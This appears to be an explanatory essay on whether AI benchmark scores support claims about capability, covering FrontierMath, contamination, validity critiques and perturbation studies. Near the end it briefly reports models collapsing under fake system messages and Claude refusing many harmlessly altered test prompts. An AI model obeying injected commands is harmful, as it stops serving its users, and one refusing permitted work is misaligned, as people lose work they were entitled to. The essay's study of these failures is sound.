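# Benchmarks and Trend Lines as Disputed Evidence of AI Capability

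## How a test score becomes a claim about AI capability

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Companies publish tables of benchmark scores when they announce new models, and forecasters plot scores over the years to judge how soon AI will be able to do a given job or cause a given kind of damage. Researchers have long argued about whether the scores support such forecasts. Some read a steep rise in scores as a warning that very capable systems are close, while others think it shows only that the software has got better at tests.

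### One question and its score

ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, is a simple example. For each photo, the software under test picks five labels out of 1,000, and its answer counts as correct if the right label is among the five. The score is the share of photos it gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, by the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), shows that this rule can produce odd results. For a photo of a dog labeled "miniature schnauzer", a system that guesses miniature schnauzer, tiger, pirate, shovel and fan gets full credit. A system that guesses standard schnauzer, giant schnauzer, mailbox, street sign and Irish terrier gets none, though all five make sense for a dog sitting on a street. Allowing five guesses is still reasonable because, by one estimate the paper cites, about a fifth of ImageNet photos have more than one plausible label.

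Tests like this began as a response to AI researchers' unmet promises. In the 1960s researchers told DARPA, the US military's research agency, that they would solve translation and vision within months or years, and they didn't. In the late 1980s the agency turned to narrow problems with hidden test data so that its officials could check for progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now use benchmarks to support claims about general ability, the kind of claim benchmarks once replaced.

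Current tests for language models are much harder, but the scoring is just as coarse. FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and Tier 4 is the hardest part of the set. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can reason at length and run Python code before submitting a short program that returns its answer. A correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, with no credit for the reasoning.

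The harness (or scaffold) is the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test, and it can change the score considerably. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 the institute gave models ten times as much text to work with, because a growing number were reaching the limit. Connection problems can also affect a score. When Epoch tested xAI's Grok 4, 8 of the 48 attempts ran into errors or timeouts, and such attempts generally counted as wrong, so the published score of 2% partly reflects server problems.

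### From the score to a forecast

Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general problem as M(F) ∧ A → I, meaning that a measurement M of some models F supports an inference I only together with assumptions A. The further the conclusion is from the test, the more assumptions it needs. Their scheme covers the steps from the score to a named ability and then to decisions. A forecast needs further steps that deal with time. Here is the whole route for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026.

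| Step | The claim | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Items to score | Astra gets about 98% of Tier 4 right | The answer key is correct and the harness gave the model a fair try |
| Score to similar questions | It would do about as well on new problems of this kind | The model hadn't seen the questions, and they are a large enough, fair sample |
| Similar questions to a named ability | It is good at research-level mathematics | The test covers what the name covers, and other tests agree |
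| Comparison over time | Models have improved enormously since 2025 | The test and its conditions stayed the same, and the scores have a meaningful unit |
| Extrapolation | They will be far better in two years | Whatever drove the improvement continues |
| Claim about the world | AI will then do much of mathematicians' work | Success on the test carries over to the work |

Freiesleben and Zezulka borrow a comparison from the testing theorist Michael Kane, who likens the steps between a test score and the conclusion drawn from it to the spans of a bridge. One faulty step can undermine the conclusion even if all the others are sound.

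Using a test score to infer how a model would do on similar questions is the step statisticians understand best. The main threat to this inference is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in a model's training data. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, follow the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree, ranging from repeating a published solution to recombining published techniques, which can be legitimate research. Small sample size also makes the inference less reliable. A model that gets a share p of n questions right has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model that scored 19% on 48 problems, this is about 6 percentage points, the same margin that Epoch AI published. Small gaps between models on a test that short are therefore weak evidence that one model is better.

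Treating a score as evidence of a named ability raises the question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability people say it measures. ImageNet has the best-studied record on this question. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how Recht and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark with new photos collected in the same way as the originals. Models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. Other image tests gave a similar pattern. ImageNet therefore supports claims about which model is better much more strongly than claims about how good any model is. This is a problem for forecasters who draw trend lines, because they need to know how much better this year's model is than last year's, and a ranking shows only that it is better.

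*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that slopes and turning points on a chart mean nothing unless the scores have natural units, which most don't. The writer says they have no real background in benchmarking or statistics, but the point seems right. Going from 10% to 40% on Tier 4 covers the same distance on a chart as going from 40% to 70%, but whether it takes the same gain in mathematical ability depends on how hard the problems in each stretch are. METR's time horizon, which tracks the length of tasks AI can complete, is appealing partly because it is measured in hours.

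Percentage scores also stop at 100, so a trend line through them can't forecast progress beyond that point. An open-ended measure avoids this limit, but extending its trend still assumes that the money, chips and ideas behind past gains will keep coming.

The claim about the world depends on external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test, for instance in real work. FrontierMath checks final answers, but much of a mathematician's job is choosing what to prove and then proving it. Some evidence does come from research questions that no benchmark contains. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* credits the model with helping to show that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 186 of each other, down from the best earlier bound of 240. But Adamczewski and Bloom, again following Tao, complain that results like this are "a numerator without a denominator", because companies announce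 the successes and outsiders don't learn how many problems the model tried and failed to solve.

### FrontierMath Tier 4, from 6% to 98%

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. Benchmarks have been saturating faster. On ImageNet, the best error rate took five years to fall from 28.2% to 3.57%. Tier 4, which mathematicians built to be exceptionally hard, was saturated in about fourteen months.

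On the day Epoch announced FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model was OpenAI's o4-mini, which had solved three of 48 problems (6.25%), according to Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported that month that most leading models scored zero. GPT-5 Pro then scored 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. OpenAI reports 97.6% for Astra, which works out to 40 of the 41 private problems in the current set. On September 12, 2026, QbitAI's *The Last High Wall of AI Mathematics Has Fallen!* reported that Astra had solved the last problem left unsolved by AI, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated.

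The first and last scores in that climb come from slightly different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 Tier 4 problems and removed another 7. Across all of FrontierMath it addressed errors in 42% of the problems, even though expert mathematicians had written and vetted them. The repairs raised scores across the board and left rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Even on the very generous assumption that o4-mini would have solved all 12 corrected problems on top of its original three, it would have scored 15 of 41, or 37%. The rest of the climb must have other causes. The larger text allowance may account for some of it, but Epoch made that change because newer models had started to work for longer.

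Contamination is the more serious suspicion, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see part of it. OpenAI had 28 of the original set's 48 private problems, with solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. When Epoch compared results on the two groups, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it couldn't. Cheating would produce the opposite pattern, though with so few problems the gap could easily be chance. Astra missed only one problem in total, so it can't have done badly on the held-back ones. Questions could still leak in other ways, because they pass through somebody's servers every time a model takes the test. Because of this risk, Epoch ran a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on another firm's machines.

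The improvement looks real, but a model that saturates one test can still fail at harder mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom built a successor from 68 unsolved problems of the kind the mathematician Paul Erdős liked to pose. A model has to prove or disprove a conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra scored 3%, and the four other systems they tried scored zero. Within a few weeks, the same model had scored about 98% on one very hard mathematics test and 3% on another, so people could choose whichever score supported their claim about AI.

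### Who relies on the results

Regulators are among those who treat test scores as evidence of AI capability. The European Union's AI Act lists benchmarks among the ways to show whether a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", a finding that brings extra legal duties for its developer.

Companies use test results to decide what they may release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a safety policy that ties precautions to levels of dangerous ability, and OpenAI says Astra meets the "Critical" threshold in cybersecurity. The launch version refuses advanced requests such as writing a demonstration attack on a software flaw. Part of the evidence for the "Critical" rating was a perfect score on ExploitBench, where models turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might already have been exposed to those flaws, so it built a second test from flaws of the previous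 three months. Astra scored 39.0% on it, against 5.5% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer test may be harder, so the drop from 100% doesn't prove that Astra had been exposed to the older flaws, but it does suggest that the gap between the models is a more reliable finding than the perfect score.

Wall Street investors also study the time-horizon chart from METR, a nonprofit with about 30 staff, for signs that the AI boom is speeding up or fading, according to a 2026 article in The Indian Express. The article repeats the joke that the chart is holding up the world's stock markets, which is an exaggeration, since AI companies also have customers and revenue.

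### Who argues about them

Ethics and fairness scholars study the harms, biases and power relations of AI systems already in use. They include Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a computer scientist known for auditing commercial AI, the linguist Emily Bender, and Hanna Wallach of Microsoft Research, who applies social science measurement theory to AI. They want evidence of whether a particular system works, and for whom, before a hospital or welfare office relies on it. A high average can hide a system's failures for a particular group, so Freiesleben and Zezulka count fairness across subgroups among the conditions for acting on a score at all. In The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024), experts were most worried about companies that advertise test results in fields like health care and law.

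Safety researchers want to know how soon AI could become capable of severe harm. They fear that a system able to do very long programming tasks could build a better version of itself, which could build a better one again, so evidence that arrives after the fact is not much use to them. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests leading models so that the public and policymakers can see how fast AI is improving. Beth Barnes, its chief executive, isn't sure how long the trend METR has measured will last. The AI Futures Project, also in Berkeley, wrote the AI 2027 forecast.

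Independent skeptics, who belong to neither camp, broadly want to know whether a system can handle what it hasn't practiced and whether its makers' public claims are true. François Chollet designed ARC-AGI because he thought existing tests rewarded skill that a system had acquired in training. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has spent years collecting failures of language models. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who writes with Sayash Kapoor about exaggerated AI claims, told The Markup that many benchmarks "are of low quality".

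These groups overlap, and members of each disagree among themselves. When METR's researchers were asked in 2026 how likely AI was to begin rapidly improving itself that year, their answers ranged from under 1% to around 10%, according to The Indian Express. Safety researchers often quote Epoch AI's charts, and Epoch's staff discuss the gap between benchmarks and reality in *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who has helped create a benchmark himself, called the field's benchmarks "pretty fundamentally broken" in The Markup. Stanford HAI's *Smart Enough to Do Math, Dumb Enough to Fail* (2026) reports that Angelina Wang, who works on fairness, joined Olawale Salaudeen and Sanmi Koyejo in looking for tests that measure more than test-taking skill. Salaudeen and the computer scientist Moritz Hardt have also argued that ImageNet's stable rankings are enough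 to justify using it to track engineering progress.

Hardt thinks benchmarks are broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, but machine learning researchers put it on the internet, where thousands of people tuned their models against it. The field kept getting better at recognizing images, even though by the textbook this tuning should have ruined the tests.

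## The fairness scholars' case against "general" benchmarks

ImageNet tests image recognition, but people made much broader claims for it. Fei-Fei Li, who led its creation, called it an attempt to "map the entire world of objects", and other researchers cited rising scores on it as progress toward general-purpose AI. In 2021, *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, by Raji, Bender and colleagues, argued that no dataset can support such broad claims. Ethics and fairness scholars have since built on this argument, and they can now check it against data from hundreds of benchmarks.

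### A museum of everything

The title refers to a 1974 children's book in which Grover, a Sesame Street character, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms, which include a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall, follow no system, and a door labeled "Everything Else" leads outdoors. Raji and colleagues think AI researchers make the same mistake as the museum when they treat a collection of test items as a measure of "visual understanding" or "language understanding".

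The fairness scholars begin with the purpose of the tests. Early benchmarks dealt with practical jobs such as transcribing speech, so a critic only had to ask whether the test resembled the job. ImageNet was meant to be much broader. It had 100 times as many images as the most popular earlier collections, in 20 times as many categories, and its size made it look like a test of vision in general. GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation) was meant to be similarly broad for text. Someone who knows a language can use it for any task, so GLUE combined several tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another, to test whether a system could do the same. In January 2021 a Microsoft model passed the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's harder successor, and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

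The next step in the argument is that neither ImageNet's team nor GLUE's based its choice of contents on a theory of what seeing or understanding involves. ImageNet's team took its categories almost unchanged from WordNet, a database of English words that other researchers had built for other purposes. GLUE's team asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and discarded tasks mainly because they had licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. The resulting benchmark is entirely in English and includes nothing on pragmatics, the study of what people mean beyond their literal words.

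A benchmark's contents also come from particular places. An analysis of the 2011 version of ImageNet traced 45% of its pictures to the United States and only about 2% to China and India combined. If ImageNet's makers had searched the web in Hindi, the pictures for "wedding" and "spice" would have looked quite different. Raji and colleagues conclude that a score measures how a system handles the benchmark's contents, and that adding more contents won't make it a measure of general ability.

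This argument needs more than the fact that a dataset is finite. Pollsters can estimate the views of a whole country from a thousand people because they know roughly who lives there and can draw a sample. Nobody has a list of everything that counts as understanding English, so GLUE could not be a fair sample of it. GLUE used tasks that other researchers found interesting, and no formula turns results on those tasks into an estimate of general understanding. This version of the argument seems right to me as far as it goes, but researchers can still sample an ability if they define it narrowly enough.

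Raji and colleagues want benchmarks to be used for concrete, well-defined tasks. For broader questions, they suggest other methods, such as audits, deliberately difficult test cases, error analysis and separate results for different groups of people. They also say that they "do not deny the utility of such benchmarks".

They worry about what happens when people believe a benchmark is "general." Researchers concentrate on whatever raises the score, as in the 1960s, when chess led the field to favor one family of search methods and neglect others. Companies advertise their scores, and Baidu, the Chinese search company, cheated on ImageNet to make its products look better. An average score can also hide which people a system fails, as happened with commercial face recognition. They quote the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff, who points out that 80% accuracy may be good enough for classifying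 irises but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. The paper gives examples of harm but doesn't estimate how often it occurs.

### Defining the ability first

The complaint about undefined abilities comes from social science. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) brought it into computing by distinguishing a construct from its operationalization. A construct is something nobody can observe directly, such as a person's socioeconomic status. Its operationalization is whatever researchers measure in its place, such as income. The measure can misrepresent the construct, as when an artist with a fortune and a small salary counts as poor.

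They argue that many of the harms blamed on biased software arise because designers forget this difference. Their clearest example is software that selects American patients for extra care. The designers wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs but used the cost of care to represent need. Patients with poor access to doctors incur lower costs than equally sick patients with better access. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues analyzed one such system and found that only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar expected costs were not equally healthy.

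In *Position*, Wallach, Desai and a larger group of colleagues (2025) apply the same thinking to chatbots and other generative AI. They divide measurement into four levels, adapted from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. FrontierMath, which they mention only in passing, illustrates how the levels work.

| Level | Meaning | FrontierMath Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Background concept | Everything people might mean by a term | Mathematical ability, which educators and philosophers define in different ways |
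| Systematized concept | An explicit definition that ties the term to things one can observe | Only a sketch: AI's potential contributions to mathematical research |
| Measurement instruments | The items, rules and procedures that produce the numbers | Very hard problems with known answers, and one point for each correct answer |
| Measurements | The numbers | 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra |

Wallach and colleagues complain that AI researchers tend to go straight from a background concept to an instrument for measuring it, without first defining the concept precisely. To write that definition for FrontierMath, someone would have to decide which contributions to research count and how much. Mathematicians who have never seen the scoring code could debate those decisions, which is a large part of the appeal of writing the definition down.

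A definition also helps explain how Astra could nearly complete Tier 4 yet fail on almost all of the unsolved Erdős problems. Tier 4 measures whether a model can find answers specialists already have, while the Erdős set measures whether it can solve problems nobody has solved.

Once a concept has been defined, Wallach and colleagues suggest checking test scores against the definition with seven kinds of evidence. Several are simple enough to try on FrontierMath. Content validity means that the test covers the important parts of the concept, and a test that checks only final answers leaves out much of research. Predictive validity would require high-scoring models to be more useful to mathematicians. Discriminant validity means that scores don't follow something irrelevant. On some other mathematics tests, scores have followed how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data.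 Consequential validity covers the effects of using the test at all, such as pushing companies toward problems with answers that a computer can check.

### What reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how often benchmark creators do any of this. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at leading machine learning and language processing conferences. A keyword search left 2,189, and a small OpenAI model screened those down to 522. Then 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

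About 78% of the papers defined what they set out to measure. The reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, meaning people use the term in several ways or have no clear definition of it. These figures imply that roughly 59% of the benchmarks had either a contested definition or none.

Sampling was often casual as well. In 12.3% of cases the creators relied entirely on convenience samples, meaning questions that were easy to obtain, and in another 27.0% they did so partly. (A later passage in the paper gives 27.0% as the total.) Bean and colleagues illustrate the problem with the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Students take it without a calculator, so its writers choose easy numbers, and a model's score on it wouldn't predict how well the model handles larger ones.

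Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Readers of the other 84% had little help in judging whether one model's lead over another was due to chance.

The review is better evidence about researchers' habits than about whether any particular score is misleading. A team that skipped the statistics may still have built a good test, and 53.4% of the papers did offer some evidence of validity. The reviewers' judgments were also somewhat uncertain. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also left out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which may be among those the public hears about most.

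The authors, who include Raji and staff of the UK government's AI Security Institute, make eight recommendations:

- define the ability precisely;
- keep other skills, such as following a fussy answer format, from affecting the score;
- choose questions that represent the whole task;
- explain the limits of any reused data;
- check for contamination;
- use statistics to compare models;
- study the mistakes that models make;
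- explain why the test is evidence of the ability.

They apply these to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They consider it a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics, though contamination has probably raised scores over time. They doubt its validity only when people treat it as a test of logical reasoning. Whether a benchmark is valid evidently depends on how broad an ability people claim it measures.

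### Whether tests with the same name agree

Reading papers shows whether a benchmark's creators defended it, but finding out what the benchmark measures requires running it. Desai, Truong and colleagues, including Jacobs and Wallach, did this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (September 2026), which covers 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Of the benchmarks, 17 deal with capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 with safety properties such as bias and the refusal of harmful requests.

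The study relies on two old ideas from psychology. Tests of the same thing should rank models in a similar order (convergence), and tests of different things should agree less (discrimination). Desai and colleagues dropped four benchmarks on which the scores were too close together and four with formatting problems, then compared the rankings on every pair of the remaining 48. They measured agreement with the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

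Capability benchmarks passed the convergence check, since those with the same label ranked models similarly. They did badly on the discrimination check, because reasoning benchmarks often agreed with knowledge benchmarks as closely as with other reasoning benchmarks.

Answers to individual questions gave the same result. The researchers used a standard model from educational testing, in which the chance of a correct answer depends only on the ability θ of the AI model and the difficulty b of the question:

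P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted this formula twice, once with a single ability for both and once with a separate ability for each. They compared how well the two versions predicted answers they had held back, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Giving a model separate abilities for reasoning and knowledge improved the predictions by only 0.011, compared with 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. In these data, reasoning and knowledge were no more distinct from each other than reasoning tests were.

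Safety benchmarks had the opposite problem. Bias tests, for instance, often correlated only weakly with one another, and some correlations were negative. Desai and colleagues are cautious about faulting the tests for this, because a model may show one form of bias without another. BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social stereotypes, is harder to excuse. One item reads, in part, "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The correct choice is that the question can't be answered. A model that assumes men are stronger will say John, but a model without that bias might also say John because it reasons badly.

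Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by an average of 0.15 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.23). Companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result when they release a model. A company could therefore appear to have made its model fairer when it had only improved the model's reasoning.

In one analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal tests, using the same scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as measuring the same concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Benchmarks that use another language model to grade answers tended to cluster regardless of what they were supposed to measure.

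OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests, did match its label. Its results agreed much more closely with other tests of that behavior than with any kind of capability test, partly because "refuses harmless requests" is much easier to define than "reasons well".

The study has limits that matter for forecasts. It left out tasks that take more than one exchange with the model, so it has no direct evidence about the long programming tasks that safety researchers rely on. Its authors also grouped the benchmarks themselves because the original descriptions were often vague. They acknowledge that a single general ability may explain many of the scores, which would be why reasoning and knowledge are so hard to separate.

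### Who chooses the test

Even if a benchmark were perfectly defined, some people would still decide what everyone else gets measured on. This is Branford and Kraft's central criticism in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who wrote that ordinary, accepted practices can produce oppression without anyone intending it. They find four of her five forms of oppression in AI benchmarking.

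Exploitation, in Young's sense, occurs when the benefits of some people's work steadily go to others. Annotators, often badly paid, write and label test questions, and researchers everywhere compete to improve the scores, but large companies are best placed to turn the improvements into products. Marginalization affects researchers who can't afford the computing power to compete, or who work on languages missing from the famous tests. An earlier study by Kraft and colleagues found that several of 20 question-answering benchmarks were skewed toward questions about men and Western places. Developers have little reason to pay for data about the rest of the world if it won't raise their scores.

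Branford and Kraft use "powerlessness" to mean taking part without any say in the rules. Members of the public, and even many professionals who build on AI models, have to take scores on trust. "Cultural imperialism" is Young's term for one group's outlook being treated as the neutral standard. Branford and Kraft's example is Perspective API, an automated service for scoring toxic language, which became the accepted measure of toxicity in a large body of research despite known biases.

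The fairness scholars don't think most researchers are to blame. They call the situation an avoidable structural injustice, meaning that nobody designed it but well-funded laboratories could change it and haven't. They want regular local evaluations and public venues where the people affected can challenge the results. They accept that science needs some shared standards, but say little about how a regulator would compare a model tested in Nairobi with one tested in Berlin.

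Branford and Kraft's paper is a philosophical argument and offers no new data on how large these harms are. In places it goes further than its evidence. They cite the review of 445 benchmarks as grounds for calling many benchmarks "largely useless", though the reviewers mostly found missing justification, a lesser fault. They also treat OpenAI's funding of FrontierMath as a scandal that invalidates the idea of evaluation, but Epoch AI's later comparison found no sign that OpenAI's access to problems had helped its model. Still, the public learned who had paid for the test only after OpenAI had used it to advertise its o3 model, which is a fair complaint regardless of the scores. They also make a fair point about Meta, whose former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said that results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit".

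### Whether a flawed test can still be useful

One reply is that an imperfect test can still tell a stronger system from a weaker one. When researchers rebuilt ImageNet with new photos, the ranking of models stayed the same. Desai and colleagues found that capability benchmarks built by different teams rank models in largely the same order, and their findings held when they analyzed models from before and after October 2024 separately. For someone who has to pick a model for general use, the one that leads on most tests is a reasonable choice.

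Wallach and colleagues reply that tests that "kind of work" are no longer enough now that people use these systems in so many real settings. That is a good answer for a hospital, but it does little to persuade someone who only wants to know which model is stronger. Jacobs and Wallach had already given a better answer, accepting prediction as a form of validity but saying that it concerns whether a measurement is useful rather than what it means. The software for selecting patients, for example, could have predicted costs perfectly and still put the wrong people first. Anyone who defends a benchmark because it is predictive therefore has to say what it predicts and check that it does.

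Agreement among benchmarks compares tests only with other tests, so it doesn't show whether they measure what they are meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a program that American courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. It counts arrests as if they were crimes. Other programs that do the same would probably agree with it, which would hide their shared error.

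The reply weakens the 2021 paper's broadest claim, that current benchmarks "do not offer meaningful measures of general capabilities". If arbitrary sets of questions keep ranking models in the same order, they probably measure something the models have in common, even if nobody can say exactly what it is. The narrower claim about benchmark names has become stronger. A high score on a reasoning benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning as distinct from knowledge, and a high accuracy score on BBQ is weak evidence of fairness.

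The objection about averages also stands, since the best model overall may not be the best for a particular group of patients or speakers. Better statistics wouldn't settle who should choose the tests, though that question is separate from whether a given score is accurate. A safety researcher who plots capability scores over time could accept nearly all of these criticisms and still have a trend to explain. These criticisms are much more damaging to a company that cites a single bias score as evidence that its model treats people fairly.

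## Altered test questions and what their failures show

Agreement among benchmarks can't show whether a model worked out its answers or recognized questions from its training data. Researchers try to find out by altering the questions in ways that shouldn't matter and measuring how far the score falls. These experiments are called perturbation studies, and a few have become standard evidence for the view that language models don't really reason. Many of the failures are real, but some have faded in newer models, and some came from mistakes in the experiments.

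### One problem, altered three ways

In one math problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and double Friday's number on Sunday, for a total of 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Changing Oliver's name to Amina doesn't affect the answer. Changing the first two numbers to 30 and 45 makes the answer 30 + 45 + 60 = 135, but the steps are the same. Adding to the original problem that five of Sunday's kiwis were a bit smaller than average leaves the answer at 190, because size doesn't affect the count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five and answered 185.

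The kiwi problem comes from *GSM-Symbolic*, by Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), most of whom worked at Apple. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) explains the idea behind such tests: a model that understands a math problem should give the same answer whether the problem uses "$5" or "5 dollars". If the model's score falls after such a change, it was probably relying on the wording.

Altering a test question is a useful check only if the change keeps the difficulty the same. Bigger numbers make the arithmetic harder for people as well as for software, and an added remark about small kiwis might make a careful reader suspect a trick. So the researcher has to show that the altered question is no harder than the original.

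### The drops on GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh and colleagues turned 100 problems from GSM8K, the set of grade-school word problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers and rules to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring whole numbers. They generated 50 versions of each, 5,000 questions in all, and gave them to 25 models. They also wrote harder versions with one or two extra conditions. In a problem about the cost of a phone call, the first added condition lowers the price per minute again after 25 minutes, and the second gives a discount on large bills. A last set, GSM-NoOp, added irrelevant remarks like the one about small kiwis.

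| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

(The paper gives some base models exactly the same scores as their chat versions, probably by mistake, so the table leaves those out.)

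Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models weren't capable of genuine logical reasoning and were copying steps from their training data. Their best evidence is the drop in scores when irrelevant remarks were added. The drop from extra conditions is much weaker evidence, because those conditions make the problem harder and students would do worse too. The paper also reports that newer models lost more than older ones on GSM-NoOp, but that is partly because the weakest models had low scores to begin with. Gemma 2B fell by only about 6 points because it had started at 11%.

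The statistical evidence for the small drops from new names and numbers is weak. Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test treats a model's score on the original 100 problems as exact, though a score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of about 3 points. They acknowledge that these drops would not be significant under the test a group of critics preferred.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the comparison again on 20 of the 25 models, leaving out OpenAI's. They used a formula that lets each template have its own difficulty:

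log-odds of a correct answer = a + b × variant + u

Here "variant" is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a rewritten one, u is the difficulty of the template, and b is the effect of rewriting. When each model was tested separately, only 8 of the 20 showed an effect that was unlikely to be due to chance. For five of those eight, the effect disappeared under all four other prompt formats the researchers tried. The rewritten problems also contained larger numbers than the originals, and adjusting for this removed the effect in half of the remaining cases.

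A drop that misses statistical significance can still be real, so Długosz and colleagues haven't shown that the other models were unaffected. They also didn't retest the questions with irrelevant remarks, on which GPT-4o lost 32 points, far more than a noisy baseline could explain.

### A check with new problems

If models had simply memorized GSM8K, they should do badly on new problems of the same kind. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested this at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. They paid people to write new problems without help from AI and kept the final 1,205, known as GSM1k, off the internet.

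The new problems were matched with unusual care to the difficulty of the old ones. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.83% of the time, where guessing would give 20%. Given 15 minutes, another group solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set was no harder.

Scores dropped by up to about 8% on the new problems. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's consistently scored lower, while GPT, Claude and Gemini models barely changed. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger drops, which suggests some memorization. But even Phi-2, which lost 6%, solved over half of the new problems. Contamination had inflated some scores but couldn't account for most of what the models could do.

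Zhang and colleagues suspected that a strong enough model learns to do the arithmetic even if it has also seen the test. They doubted that the leading companies had just been more careful with their data, because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

### Newer models on similar tests

AI companies have long since replaced the models in both studies. Nobody outside Apple can repeat GSM-NoOp exactly, because Apple never released the questions. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) describes a recreation that adds a second set of questions, padded with neutral sentences of the same length. Comparing the two sets separates the effect of a distracting remark from the effect of a longer question.

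Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, came closer to repeating the Apple study. She expanded the same 100 problems into 4,473 altered ones and said a model collapsed if its accuracy fell below 80% of its score on the originals. GPT-4o mini, a 2024 model, collapsed when the problems contained distracting or padded text, but Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025, did not. Her distracting sentences may have been easier to ignore than Apple's, but the result fits with newer models being harder to mislead this way.

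Accuracy collapsed for all four models Golsefid tested, including OpenAI's o4-mini, when the text contained conflicting commands, such as a fake system message. That may have little to do with mathematics, since companies train models to follow instructions. The models also did badly on questions with an impossible premise, where they calculated an answer instead of flagging the problem. This failure is more worrying because, as in the kiwi mistake, the models turn a sentence into arithmetic without checking that the arithmetic makes sense.

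Harsher alterations also separate strong models from weak ones. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and Pekhimenko, 2026) tested eight recent models on competition-style changes to the text, such as ciphers and reversals. The leading models mostly handled the changes, apart from Claude, which refused many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers a model's score, but it's poor evidence that the model can't do the mathematics. Among open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download, average accuracy fell by as much as 54%.

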